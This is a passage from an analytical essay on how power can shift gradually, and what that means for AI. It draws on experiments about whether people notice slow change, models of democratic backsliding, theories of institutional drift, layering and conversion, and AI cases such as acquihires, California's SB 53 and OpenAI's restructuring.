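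Concern about a single jump can also fade before legislators act. After a jump of 40, the felt gap falls to 24 in the second year and 14.4 in the third, so concern has dropped below the threshold by the time the law is due. If legislators abandon bills when the public loses interest, they might well abandon this one. With a steady rise of 8 points, the gap keeps widening towards 20. A build-up that crosses the threshold may therefore hold attention better than a one-off shock, which gives some support to the view that gradual change leaves time for a response.

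The result in the slow case depends heavily on the assumption that people's baselines move 40 per cent of the way each year. If they moved only 20 per cent, the gap from a rise of 4 points a year would tend to 20 points. Action would then start in year 7, and the law would arrive at 36 points, comfortably in time. The example shows that a slow build-up can escape notice indefinitely, but it gives no evidence on whether real ones do.

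### What the example leaves out

The index in the example rises by itself, and nobody tries to speed it up, hide it or stop it. Real companies and officials have plans, and one who understood the example would keep growth to 6 points a year to draw less response. Signé describes "salami tactics", in which advocates cut a large reform into small steps. He cites work by Johannesson and Qvist on proposals that advance in pieces, so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the full change.

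Signé also reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. In the example, this would raise the threshold or help the baseline move faster. Organised opponents can have the opposite effect. A trade union, a rival firm or a stubborn journalist may keep comparing the present with an earlier year that most people no longer think about, and can make a complaint heard even when the average voter feels no gap.

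Elections can also bring action without any rise in concern about the issue. In the collection that Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont introduce, Bevan and Greene studied British secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws) from 1987 to 2022. They found that changes of government changed what departments worked on, often in line with the winning party's manifesto. A party that had promised to limit dependence on a few suppliers could therefore start in its first year, even if concern about that dependence had not grown.

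Unrelated shocks may help or do harm. A system failure could lift a gap of 10 over the threshold for a year. But a crisis elsewhere can use up the government's capacity. Bevan and Greene found that the output of secondary legislation fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the 2015 election and the Brexit crisis that followed. In the example, two extra years of delay would turn the rise of 8 points from a success into a failure, because the law would arrive at 56.

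Friction doesn't always hold governments back in an emergency, however. Shafi and Mallinson, in the same collection, expected COVID policy to be more erratic in federal and multi-party systems, where more people can block a decision. They found no such difference across 80 countries, though federal countries did have higher death rates, which suggests trouble in carrying policies out. The crisis was apparently urgent enough to override the usual obstacles to making decisions, but those obstacles still apply when a threat never becomes urgent.

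In the example, the public's ability to see the change is also fixed, but concentrated power might reduce it. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that kurtosis in Brazil's budgets fell after the country became a democracy, and they attribute the fall partly to a democracy's greater capacity to process information. If only veto points mattered, one might expect a rise instead, since an authoritarian government has fewer people to persuade. The fall was modest and in only one country, but it suggests that a government that weakens the press and the opposition also loses some of its own ability to notice problems early.

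## Do people fail to notice or punish gradual change?

In the invented example, the outcome depended on how fast people's idea of normal shifts and on whether they act once they notice a gap between it and the current situation. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these two questions mostly in separate experiments. Some researchers test whether people notice a slow change at all, while others tell voters about every step and test whether they punish the person responsible.

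### The penny jars

The best-known laboratory evidence that people tolerate gradual wrongdoing comes from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its first study, 76 people, mostly students, played a role roughly like an auditor's. They looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and approved or rejected the estimate. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection, so they earned more by approving inflated estimates. But a computer checked about one decision in ten, and took $5 from anyone who had approved an estimate that was too far off.

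Gino and Bazerman showed participants estimates of the money in a jar that always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11, and from then on both groups saw identical estimates. Gino and Bazerman reported that across four studies people objected less when the exaggeration had grown slowly, partly because they failed to notice it. One reason they suggested was that people judge new behaviour against past behaviour, so their baseline shifts.

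The original study's design had a weakness. In the gradual condition, the estimates passed the 10 per cent limit in round 4, so by round 11 those participants had had seven chances to approve a false estimate. Someone who had just signed for $13.60 might sign for $14 to be consistent, even if they had noticed that the estimate was too high.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. He explained why in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who wrote papers with Francesca Gino report what they know about the data. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list of findings that researchers could not reproduce, records one failed attempt for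 this paper, possibly the same one.

This doesn't show whether people punish slow wrongdoing as readily as sudden wrongdoing, so arguing that they don't requires other evidence.

### Seeing a slow change

Research on how people perceive climate change is more reliable. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) asked participants how much climate change had affected a fictional town. Some participants first saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures, while others saw a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data so that the trend over time was equally strong.

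People who saw the lake record rated the effect as larger than people who saw the temperature record did. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. The difference is modest, but the team found it again with real lake and temperature data.

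*Informing the Boiling Frog*, on Springer Nature Communities, adds that the lake group also believed the temperature had changed more, even though only the other group had seen any temperatures. A follow-up with 398 people suggests why. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to say that the pattern had shifted at some point, and they agreed more closely on the year. The trend contained no such break, but a lake that freezes in most of the earlier years and few of the later ones produces a run of yeses followed by a run of noes, and people may see a sudden change where one run gives way to the other. Skating on a frozen lake may also mean more to people than a line on a graph, and the team accepts that emotional connection could play a part.

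Liu and colleagues present the result as a cognitive basis for the "boiling frog" effect. That goes somewhat beyond the experiments, because participants neither lived through a slow warming nor saw a sudden one for comparison. They also saw the whole record at once, so they did not need to remember past winters. The experiments do establish that people can see the same slow trend as gradual or abrupt depending on which measure they see. In the benefits agency, the share of cases that a company's system decides is like the temperature graph. Whether the agency could still decide cases without the company is closer to the lake, because at some point the answer changes from yes to no.

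On memory, the team's account cites Moore and colleagues (2019), who reported that unusual temperatures rapidly become less remarkable to people and warned that this may obscure public perception of climate change. This is closer to a shifting baseline, since it concerns conditions that people live with. Still, people can stop remarking on heat that they mind. A politician who raised the subject might find a ready audience if people still mind the heat, but would have much less chance of finding one if they don't.

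Weather also differs from concentrated power in two ways. Most people experience weather directly, and it varies so much from day to day that a trend of a degree or two is hard to notice. Power that builds up in an agency's contracts may grow steadily, but few people outside the agency will experience that growth.

### Six acts by a governor

*Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) tested how people respond when they know about every step. *Democratic backsliding* is the gradual erosion of democratic institutions by an elected government. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor of their state. The governor shared their views on taxes, immigration, school funding and marijuana, and belonged to their party (independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party). This made it a hard test, because earlier experiments had found that voters often excuse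 undemocratic behaviour in politicians they agree with.

The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote for removal in a recall election, which 19 states allow and which can end a governor's term early. For three of the four groups, all six actions were undemocratic. Yeung had asked 1,568 other people to rate how harmful such acts were to democracy, and they put these six in the following order, from mildest to most severe:

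1. barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan, non-profit groups that help run elections;
2. supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates;
3. banning rallies by extremists of the opposing party in the state capital;
4. ruling by executive order when legislators from the opposing party did not pass what the governor wanted;
5. signing an electoral map that gave the governor's party a few extra seats despite a decline in the polls;
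6. proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party would have more control over elections.

One group read about the acts in this order, another in reverse, and a third in a mixed order. The control group read about six controversial actions that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill or deferring the budget.

| Order of severity | Removal in any period, compared with control | Never voted for removal |
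|---|---|---|
| Rising | 37% likelier | 18–19% |
| Mixed | 43% likelier | 18–19% |
| Falling | 81% likelier | 18–19% |
| Control (no undemocratic acts) | – | 40% |

The middle column compares how likely people who had not yet voted for removal were to do so at each step. Its figures are averages, but Yeung found signs that the differences between groups changed over the six periods, so the running totals are also useful. After the first act, 30 per cent of the rising group had voted for removal, against 52 per cent of the falling group. After the second, the totals were 46 and about 68 per cent. A governor who began with the worst act would therefore have lost a majority at once, while one who built up to it would have kept a majority until at least the third act, six months after the first. By the sixth act, the difference between the two groups' totals had disappeared.

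Rising severity therefore delayed punishment but did not prevent it. This is evidence against the idea that people will tolerate anything if it comes in the right order, at least when someone keeps them informed.

Between 18 and 19 per cent stood by the governor throughout, whatever the order. Yeung looked for traits that predicted this loyalty and found only a weak predictor, which was how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were only two to five percentage points more likely to be loyal.

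### Why the milder start bought time

One explanation for late reactions is that citizens don't know whether their leader wants to dismantle democracy. Yeung draws on a model of this uncertainty by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025). In the model, a leader with that aim can start with mild acts that an ordinary politician might also commit, and use them to prepare for larger ones. Citizens may see every act clearly and still have good reason to wait for more evidence. On this account, they need better information about what the leader intends, and teaching them to pay closer attention would not help much.

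A simpler explanation is that people add up what they have seen. After two acts, the rising group had seen the two mildest and the falling group the two worst, so the rising group had less to object to. After six, both groups had seen the same acts and had voted for removal in nearly equal numbers. Yeung suggests that some people may turn against a governor once the total harm they have seen passes a threshold. Among those in the falling group who did not vote for removal after the worst act, a third did so after the next one, although it was slightly milder. This also fits the idea that people add up the acts, though some of them may only have needed a second chance to answer.

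Adding up the acts resembles the threshold model in which ignored pressure carries over. If respondents' standards had instead shifted with each act, the rising group should have been more tolerant by the end, and it wasn't. But respondents read about fifteen months of events in a single sitting, so standards that take years to shift had no time to do so. The experiment is therefore evidence against a very fast shift in standards, but it barely tests for a slow one.

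The most surprising result is how well the mixed order protected governors. Before collecting the data, Yeung registered a prediction that rising severity would protect them best. The rising order did only slightly better than the mixed one, making removal 4.4 per cent less likely in any period, a difference that could easily be chance. Opening with the worst act did make removal more likely. If this also applies to power gathered through AI, a build-up could delay a response without anyone planning it. The competitive process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each firm or ministry hands a bit more control to AI for its own reasons, might delay a response about as well as a deliberate strategy.

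### When a threat makes a leader more popular

In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato give a reason to expect almost the opposite of Yeung's result. In their model, a leader can gain support by attacking democratic rules early, even though most citizens dislike such attacks. The leader first decides whether to challenge a rule, then citizens form their expectations, and then the leader decides how far to go. If citizens expect the worst and the leader partly backs down, they feel relieved and judge the leader more favorably.

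A citizen's satisfaction with the outcome is θ(1 + *d*) − *d*. Here θ measures how much they like the direction of the leader's policies, and *d* is how far the attack on the rules goes, from 0 for no attack to 1 for a full one. The citizen's overall judgement is then

satisfaction + η × (satisfaction − expected satisfaction)

where η is the weight of relief or disappointment. The citizen supports the leader if the result is zero or more.

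Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is −0.1 and η is 1. If the leader respects the rules, satisfaction is −0.1, as expected, and the citizen withholds support. If the leader threatens the courts and the citizen expects *d* to be 0.7, expected satisfaction falls to −0.87. The leader then retreats, reducing *d* to 0.2. Satisfaction is now −0.32, which is lower than if the leader had left the courts alone but 0.55 higher than the citizen expected. The overall judgement is −0.32 + 0.55 = 0.23, so the citizen now supports the leader despite the damage to the courts. Carrying out the whole threat would have lowered the judgement to −1.53.

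This tactic works only while citizens are unsure what kind of leader they have. In the model, citizens' expectations are right on average, so they have reason to fear a full attack only because some leaders do carry one out. Grillo and Prato therefore expect such challenges where parties have weak programmes and voters can't infer much from a party label. They also find that a more polarised public makes challenges rarer but more severe, because support for a leader then depends less on what the leader does.

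The model's main example is the Italian politician Matteo Salvini's clash with the country's president in 2018 over the choice of finance minister. A less controversial candidate got the post, and Salvini's approval rating rose by 9 points during the dispute. This rise fits the model, though a politician's rating can rise over a month for many other reasons.

Yeung's respondents removed the governor fastest when the worst act came first, which contradicts the idea that a leader can safely start that way. Many voted for removal before milder acts could bring any relief. But Yeung did not design the experiment to test Grillo and Prato's model, and it does so imperfectly. When the acts run from worst to mildest, the governor never backs down and commits five more violations after the first. The main measure also records only a respondent's first vote for removal, so anyone who later relented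 still counts as having punished the governor. A threat followed by a real retreat might still benefit a leader who survives the first reaction.

The same could happen with a supplier. If an AI firm told a ministry it would triple its prices, then settled for a 50% increase, the minister might present the deal as a success, even though the firm had just shown how much it could demand.

### From governors to companies

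Yeung told respondents about every act, in neutral language and without any excuses from the governor. The experiment therefore measures willingness to punish, and gives little evidence about whether people would have noticed the acts unprompted. Yeung argues that in real campaigns other politicians have strong reasons to remind voters of what an incumbent has done. That is a reasonable argument for a governor, who faces an opposition party. A company that supplies software to a benefits agency may have rivals, but they could want the same kind of contract and so have little reason to criticise the arrangement itself.

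The steps were also not very small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the earlier survey rated the mildest act's harm to democracy at 50 on average, and the worst act's at 68. Even the governor who started gently began with an act that many people recognised as a violation. The worry about AI is that power could be concentrated through steps that few people would recognise as violations, such as renewing a contract or moving another one per cent of cases to an automated system. Yeung compared different orders of noticeable acts, so the results may not extend to hundreds of steps that each seem harmless.

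Voting for removal was also easy because the question named no opponent, so respondents could reject the governor without choosing someone from the other party. Yeung contrasts this with Graham and Svolik (2020), who had people choose between candidates and concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first. Even in the control group, 60 per cent voted at some point to remove a governor of their own party (or, for independents, one who shared their policies) over matters like a veto or a late budget. Being asked the same question six times probably explains some of those votes.

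Actual recalls are much harder. Californians have tried to recall their governor 55 times since 1913, and such efforts rarely succeed anywhere in the country. Yeung replies that rare success can mean the threat works, because governors who fear a recall will behave. That may be true of governors, but the public has no recall vote against a company. To limit a company's power, people would have to persuade a legislature, regulator or court to act for them, and any of these could stop at one of the earlier steps of a political response.

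The experiment also left the recall election intact through all six acts, so a six-month delay did respondents very little harm. If governors had been able to abolish recall elections after the second act, a governor who began with the worst act would already have lost a majority, while one who began with the mildest would still have been in office.

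## How can power shift while the rules stay the same, and where has this happened with AI?

In the experiment with the imaginary governor, respondents always had an act to judge. But a rule can also stop protecting people when nobody does anything worth judging, because its text stays the same while the world around it changes. Political scientists have spent about two decades categorizing the ways this happens. Observers can use these categories to know what to look for with AI when there has been no vote or violation.

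### Four forms of gradual change

Streeck and Thelen, in their *Introduction* (2005) to a book on the economies of rich democracies, complained that researchers tended to understate change, or to treat whatever they saw as minor adjustments that kept the old system going. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), followed Streeck and Thelen's earlier work in distinguishing four forms:

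- **Displacement** removes old rules and introduces new ones. A revolution can do this overnight, but it can also be slow, as when market institutions in China drew people away from state-controlled ones.
- **Layering** adds new rules beside old ones, which gradually alters how the whole works. European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions managed to add voluntary private pensions alongside them, and hoped that the balance would shift over time.
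- **Drift** is a change in what a rule achieves because circumstances changed and nobody updated the rule. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them, which helped it stay dominant.
- **Conversion** turns an existing rule or organisation to a new purpose, usually by reinterpretation. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress meant it to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also "in restraint of trade".

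Of the four kinds of gradual change, only drift and conversion leave the text of a rule untouched, and none of the four has to concentrate power. In Britain, a few modest reforms, decades apart, took a good deal of power away from an established elite. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish the House of Lords, then a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but never did. Instead, as Mahoney and Thelen recount, successive governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000.

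The best-known account of drift, Hacker's (2004) *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, concerns American social policy. Most researchers thought the welfare state had survived the attempts to cut it in the 1980s and 1990s. Hacker agreed that most of the programmes remained, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as jobs became less secure and families changed.

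One of Hacker's examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. Hardly anyone noticed a clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid for care directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. When the states later tried to help the growing number of people without insurance, the clause hindered them. From then on, employers only had to stop Congress from revising it, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and the many points at which a bill can be blocked.

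Someone counting new laws would have found none. To find drift, researchers have to look for updates to the rules that failed or that nobody attempted.

### When should each form occur?

Mahoney and Thelen predict the form of change from whether defenders of the existing arrangement have strong *veto possibilities*, meaning ways to block a change, and how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

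When a rule's defenders can block change, reformers will struggle to replace the rule or openly redirect it, so they add something alongside it or let it weaken. A rule is more likely to weaken if officials can decide how strictly to enforce it. American workplace safety law, for example, has had very different effects under different presidents, depending on how vigorously officials enforced it.

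Mahoney and Thelen adapted their table from one by Hacker, but the result is so different that the two disagree in every cell:

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is easy to block** | Mahoney and Thelen: layering. Hacker: drift | Mahoney and Thelen: drift. Hacker: conversion |
| **Change is hard to block** | Mahoney and Thelen: displacement. Hacker: layering | Mahoney and Thelen: conversion. Hacker: formal revision |

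They disagree partly because the columns in Hacker's table also account for how strong a policy's supporters are. The rest of the disagreement is about the effect of discretion. Hacker reasons that if officials have discretion over how a rule is applied, somebody will put it to new uses, so drift happens mainly to rules that leave no discretion. Mahoney and Thelen think discretion gives officials room to neglect a rule.

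For anyone drafting an AI law, Hacker's view implies that precise rules are the most likely to fall out of date, while Mahoney and Thelen's implies that vague rules are at greater risk, because officials can quietly stop enforcing them.

### Drift: taking over a firm without buying it

Merger law is based on the assumption that a company that wants another company's business will buy that company. But an AI start-up may consist of little more than a skilled team and the technology it has built, so a larger firm can license the technology and hire the team without buying the start-up.

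In March 2024, Microsoft hired nearly the whole team of Inflection, a two-year-old start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, including two of its founders. The full decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), sets out the terms. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and lent back some of the engineers for technical support.

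British law lets the CMA review a deal if two "enterprises" stop being distinct, and the CMA found that they had. It interprets an enterprise as a set of business activities that need not be a legal entity, and a team with the relevant know-how may count even if no other assets come with it. The deal also passed a size test because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of UK visits to chatbots, although Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA reached that total by including ChatGPT in Microsoft's share, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it influence over the company's policy.

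The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and had failed to gain more, and competitors could easily copy its main selling point, an ability to hold emotional conversations. *UK Merger Control* (2024), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, calls this the first published decision by a competition authority on such an "acquihire".

British officials applied a 2002 law to a kind of deal that its drafters had probably not imagined, and they did so within six months, so the rule did not drift in this case. But the CMA did not launch its inquiry until July, about four months after Microsoft announced the hiring. If it had found a problem, it could hardly have ordered the engineers to return to their former employer.

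The European Commission also thought the deal amounted to a merger, but Inflection's sales were too low for an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, under a reading of the law that the Commission had adopted in 2021 to catch purchases of promising firms with little revenue. In September 2024 the EU's highest court rejected that reading in an unrelated case, and the seven withdrew their requests. This case is much closer to drift, because the sales thresholds stayed the same while a new kind of valuable company appeared that had hardly any sales.

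In the United States, a 1976 law makes companies report large purchases of shares or assets before they close, so that the government can object. The law does not obviously cover a deal in which one company takes a non-exclusive licence to another's technology and hires some of its staff. Amazon made such a deal with Adept in 2024, and Google did the same with Character.AI in 2024 and Windsurf in 2025. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and several other executives.

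The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and wants to know whether the company chose this structure to avoid review. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc observes that both points may be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

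American officials have some power to act, but their main limitation is a lack of advance notice. The reporting rules tell them to disregard any arrangement a company uses to avoid reporting, and the government can challenge a harmful acquisition whether or not anyone had to report it.

Updating the rules was also feasible. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission extended the reporting rules to certain exclusive licences for drug patents, and it could have tried something similar for deals that combine a licence with mass hiring. But it is hard to find such a proposal that Microsoft or Nvidia defeated. This may therefore be drift through inattention, during a longer period of weaker antitrust enforcement in the United States.

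The buyers gained speed and certainty, and the start-ups' founders and investors generally did well too. It is less clear whether the public lost. The one authority that examined the Inflection deal in depth found no harm to competition. But regulators usually review one merger at a time, so a series of purchases could each add a few percentage points of market share and pass review, much as the benefits agency hands over one per cent of its cases every week.

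The British outcome could also change. In March 2025, the government announced that it would consult on making the size test more predictable for business. The test's flexibility, which some companies dislike, is part of the reason the CMA could examine the Inflection deal.

### Layering: laws on top of company promises

No general rule in the United States required AI developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, so they decided for themselves whether it was. Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework for making these decisions. The frameworks named dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and the safeguards the company would apply if it did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

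California's legislature then tried to go further. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Violations can be fined up to $1 million each.

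This fits Mahoney and Thelen's description of layering well. Reformers failed to replace the old arrangement, under which each company judges its own models, so they added a duty on top of it. The company still chooses its own thresholds. It can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law enforces the company's own document, including clauses like one in OpenAI's framework, which has said since April 2025 that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

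The European Union layered its rules differently, starting with a binding law, the AI Act, and adding a code of practice in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from the developers and many others. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to produce the same kind of framework that companies had already begun to write.

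Who gained from this is debatable. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon its safety policy and face little more than bad publicity. Now the state can take it to court, which is a modest shift of power towards the public. But the companies wrote the first drafts, and later legislators may find it easier to enforce those than to set their own standards.

An American precedent suggests that a weak layer can grow stronger. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 and, more or less deliberately, gave it very little power. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law so broadly that the US developed one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. SB 53 might grow in a similar way under a determined California attorney general, but it could become routine paperwork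 under an indifferent one.

### Conversion: what happened to OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said it would pursue AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its certificate of incorporation stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It kept control of the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

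That first step was layering, because OpenAI added a business beside the charity without altering the charity's purpose. Over the next few years the business grew much larger than the charity. The wording of the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, hardly changed, but managers could cite it to justify nearly anything, including a fast commercial release. An organisation founded to do research free of financial pressure had come to oversee one of the world's most commercially ambitious companies. This is roughly what Mahoney and Thelen mean by conversion, in which new supporters use ambiguities in an organisation's rules to redirect it.

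In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the board had left. The board's legal authority hadn't changed, but everyone now knew how little the board could do with it when the staff and Microsoft, the largest investor, were opposed. Four months later, Microsoft did hire most of the staff of another AI company, Inflection.

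OpenAI then proposed a formal change in December 2024. It would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit, and end the nonprofit's control over it. Former employees, charities and academics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, using their authority to supervise charities. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

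The final structure, from October 2025, has several parts:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It owns about 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent. It may receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.
- The caps on investors' returns are gone.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

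Removing the caps was displacement, since OpenAI replaced one rule with another. This case therefore contains three of the four forms, one after another. Investors and employees gained most from the 2025 change, because they can now keep profits that would otherwise have gone to the charity. The Foundation got a very valuable shareholding and kept its formal control, though the events of 2023 are a reason to doubt how much that control would matter in a serious conflict.

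Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI's business outgrew its charity, and neither attorney general did much about it in public. They extracted concessions only when OpenAI needed to change its legal form, which gave them a specific change to object to and the means to delay it. There had been no disaster to prompt them. A company that kept its old structure and went on reinterpreting its mission might never have faced that negotiation.

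### State power: surveillance without the staff

For most of the twentieth century, a government needed an enormous workforce to follow many people closely. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching one suspect around the clock for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so police rarely tried.

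A 1986 American statute generally forbids phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a court order or similar demand. It does not stop them from disclosing many of those records to private buyers, and it largely does not cover *data brokers*, firms that collect and sell personal information, often from phone apps. An agency can therefore buy from a broker what it would need a legal order to get from a phone company. A panel advising the director of national intelligence reported in 2022 that the intelligence agencies were buying a large amount of this data, some of it as sensitive as the results of targeted surveillance.

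AI lets an agency use more of this data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst needs a full day to turn raw location and purchase records into an account of one person's life. An agency that wanted 100,000 such accounts a year would need about 400 analysts. If software wrote the accounts and an analyst spent five minutes checking each one, four or five analysts would be enough. The law on buying the records would be the same in both cases, but the need for hundreds of analysts, an important limit on the records' use, would be gone.

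Much of the work is secret, so it is hard to know how far American agencies have gone in this direction. One programme became public in March 2025, when Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, so it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Those accounts were not purchased records, but AI saves the same kind of labour in reviewing them.

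The 1986 statute is a strong example of drift, because Congress considered an update but did not pass it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have barred agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The White House opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. That same month, Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries. Legislators evidently understood the trade and could act on it quickly, but they did not restrict their own government's purchases, which benefited the agencies and the brokers who sell to them.

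There is also some conversion here, because an agency chose the reading of an ambiguous rule that left it the most freedom. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought. Drift still seems the better label for the whole, since the agencies' interpretation would matter much less if the Senate had passed the bill. The gap existed before AI, but AI made it more valuable to the people who benefit from it.

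### Do the labels explain anything?

A common criticism of conversion, layering and drift is that the terms only describe change. Beland and Powell credit Daniel Béland with the point that it is often unclear whether they explain a change or just name it. For example, calling the data-purchase rules "drift" does not explain why the Senate failed to vote. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, add that the concepts came without clear indicators for telling them apart, so two researchers can easily label the same case differently.

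The two-by-two tables are supposed to answer this criticism, because they make predictions. Here is how they do on four of the cases above:

| Case | Discretion | Blocking formal change | Mahoney and Thelen predict | Hacker predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK merger review | much | hard | conversion | formal revision | regulator applied the old test to a new type of deal |
| US merger reporting | little | easy | layering | drift | probably drift |
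| OpenAI's mission | much | easy | drift | conversion | mostly conversion |
| US data purchases | little | easy | layering | drift | mostly drift |

Hacker's version does better on three of the four, and Mahoney and Thelen's on the first, if stretching an old test counts as a mild form of conversion. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the entries for discretion and blocking are judgements made with the outcomes already known. Some of them could easily go the other way, so Rocco and Thurston's complaint about indicators seems justified. For example, the American reporting rules include a clause against avoidance, which gives officials a fair amount of discretion. If that case were classed as high discretion, Mahoney and Thelen would predict drift and Hacker would be wrong.

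Another difficulty is that "drift" can come to mean any rule that predates a new technology. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many laws did not mention chatbots, and no legislature could have fixed that by the end of the year. It would be strange to call this a political choice. Scholars differ on how much choice drift requires. Hacker and colleagues define it as a rule that people deliberately hold in place while its context shifts, though Hacker had earlier allowed that drift may be entirely inadvertent. Galvin and Hacker (2020) are not quite consistent in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. They write that drift does not require active blocking, but a footnote lists among its characteristics that realistic revisions existed and that someone purposely did not adopt them.

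The stricter definition is more useful for studying concentrated power because it distinguishes a society that has not yet had time to respond from one in which somebody prevented a response. The data purchases meet this definition. American merger reporting only partly meets it, because an update was realistic but apparently nobody fought over one.

*Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2016) also notes that drift "sets a high bar" for evidence, because inaction is hard to see. It recommends comparing outcomes, checking whether later reforms reduced the drift, and paying attention to the period studied. The period is a serious problem for AI because the oldest licence-and-hire deal discussed here is less than three years old, whereas Hacker could look back over three decades of American social policy. A gap that looks like drift in December 2026 may turn out to be an ordinary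 delay.

### Drift can provoke a response

Galvin and Hacker found that drift can provoke a political reaction, which counts against the claim that gradual change escapes one. They followed four American policies from the middle of the twentieth century: labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. In each one, drift created new problems, and the people who suffered from them organised.

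Labour law is the most instructive example of power shifting while the rules stay the same. Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935 to protect unions in private companies, and last revised it in 1959. Unions tried repeatedly to modernise it. In 1992 and 1994, reform bills had majorities in both houses, but opponents defeated them with a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block a vote. The share of private-sector workers in a union fell from about a third in the 1940s to 6.4 per cent in 2018.

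But workers' advocates turned to state governments, which passed more and more laws on pay and working conditions. New organisations formed for people whom the unions had trouble reaching or whom the 1935 law excluded, such as day labourers and domestic workers. Unions also paid for campaigns that mostly mobilised non-members, including the Fight for $15, a movement for higher minimum wages.

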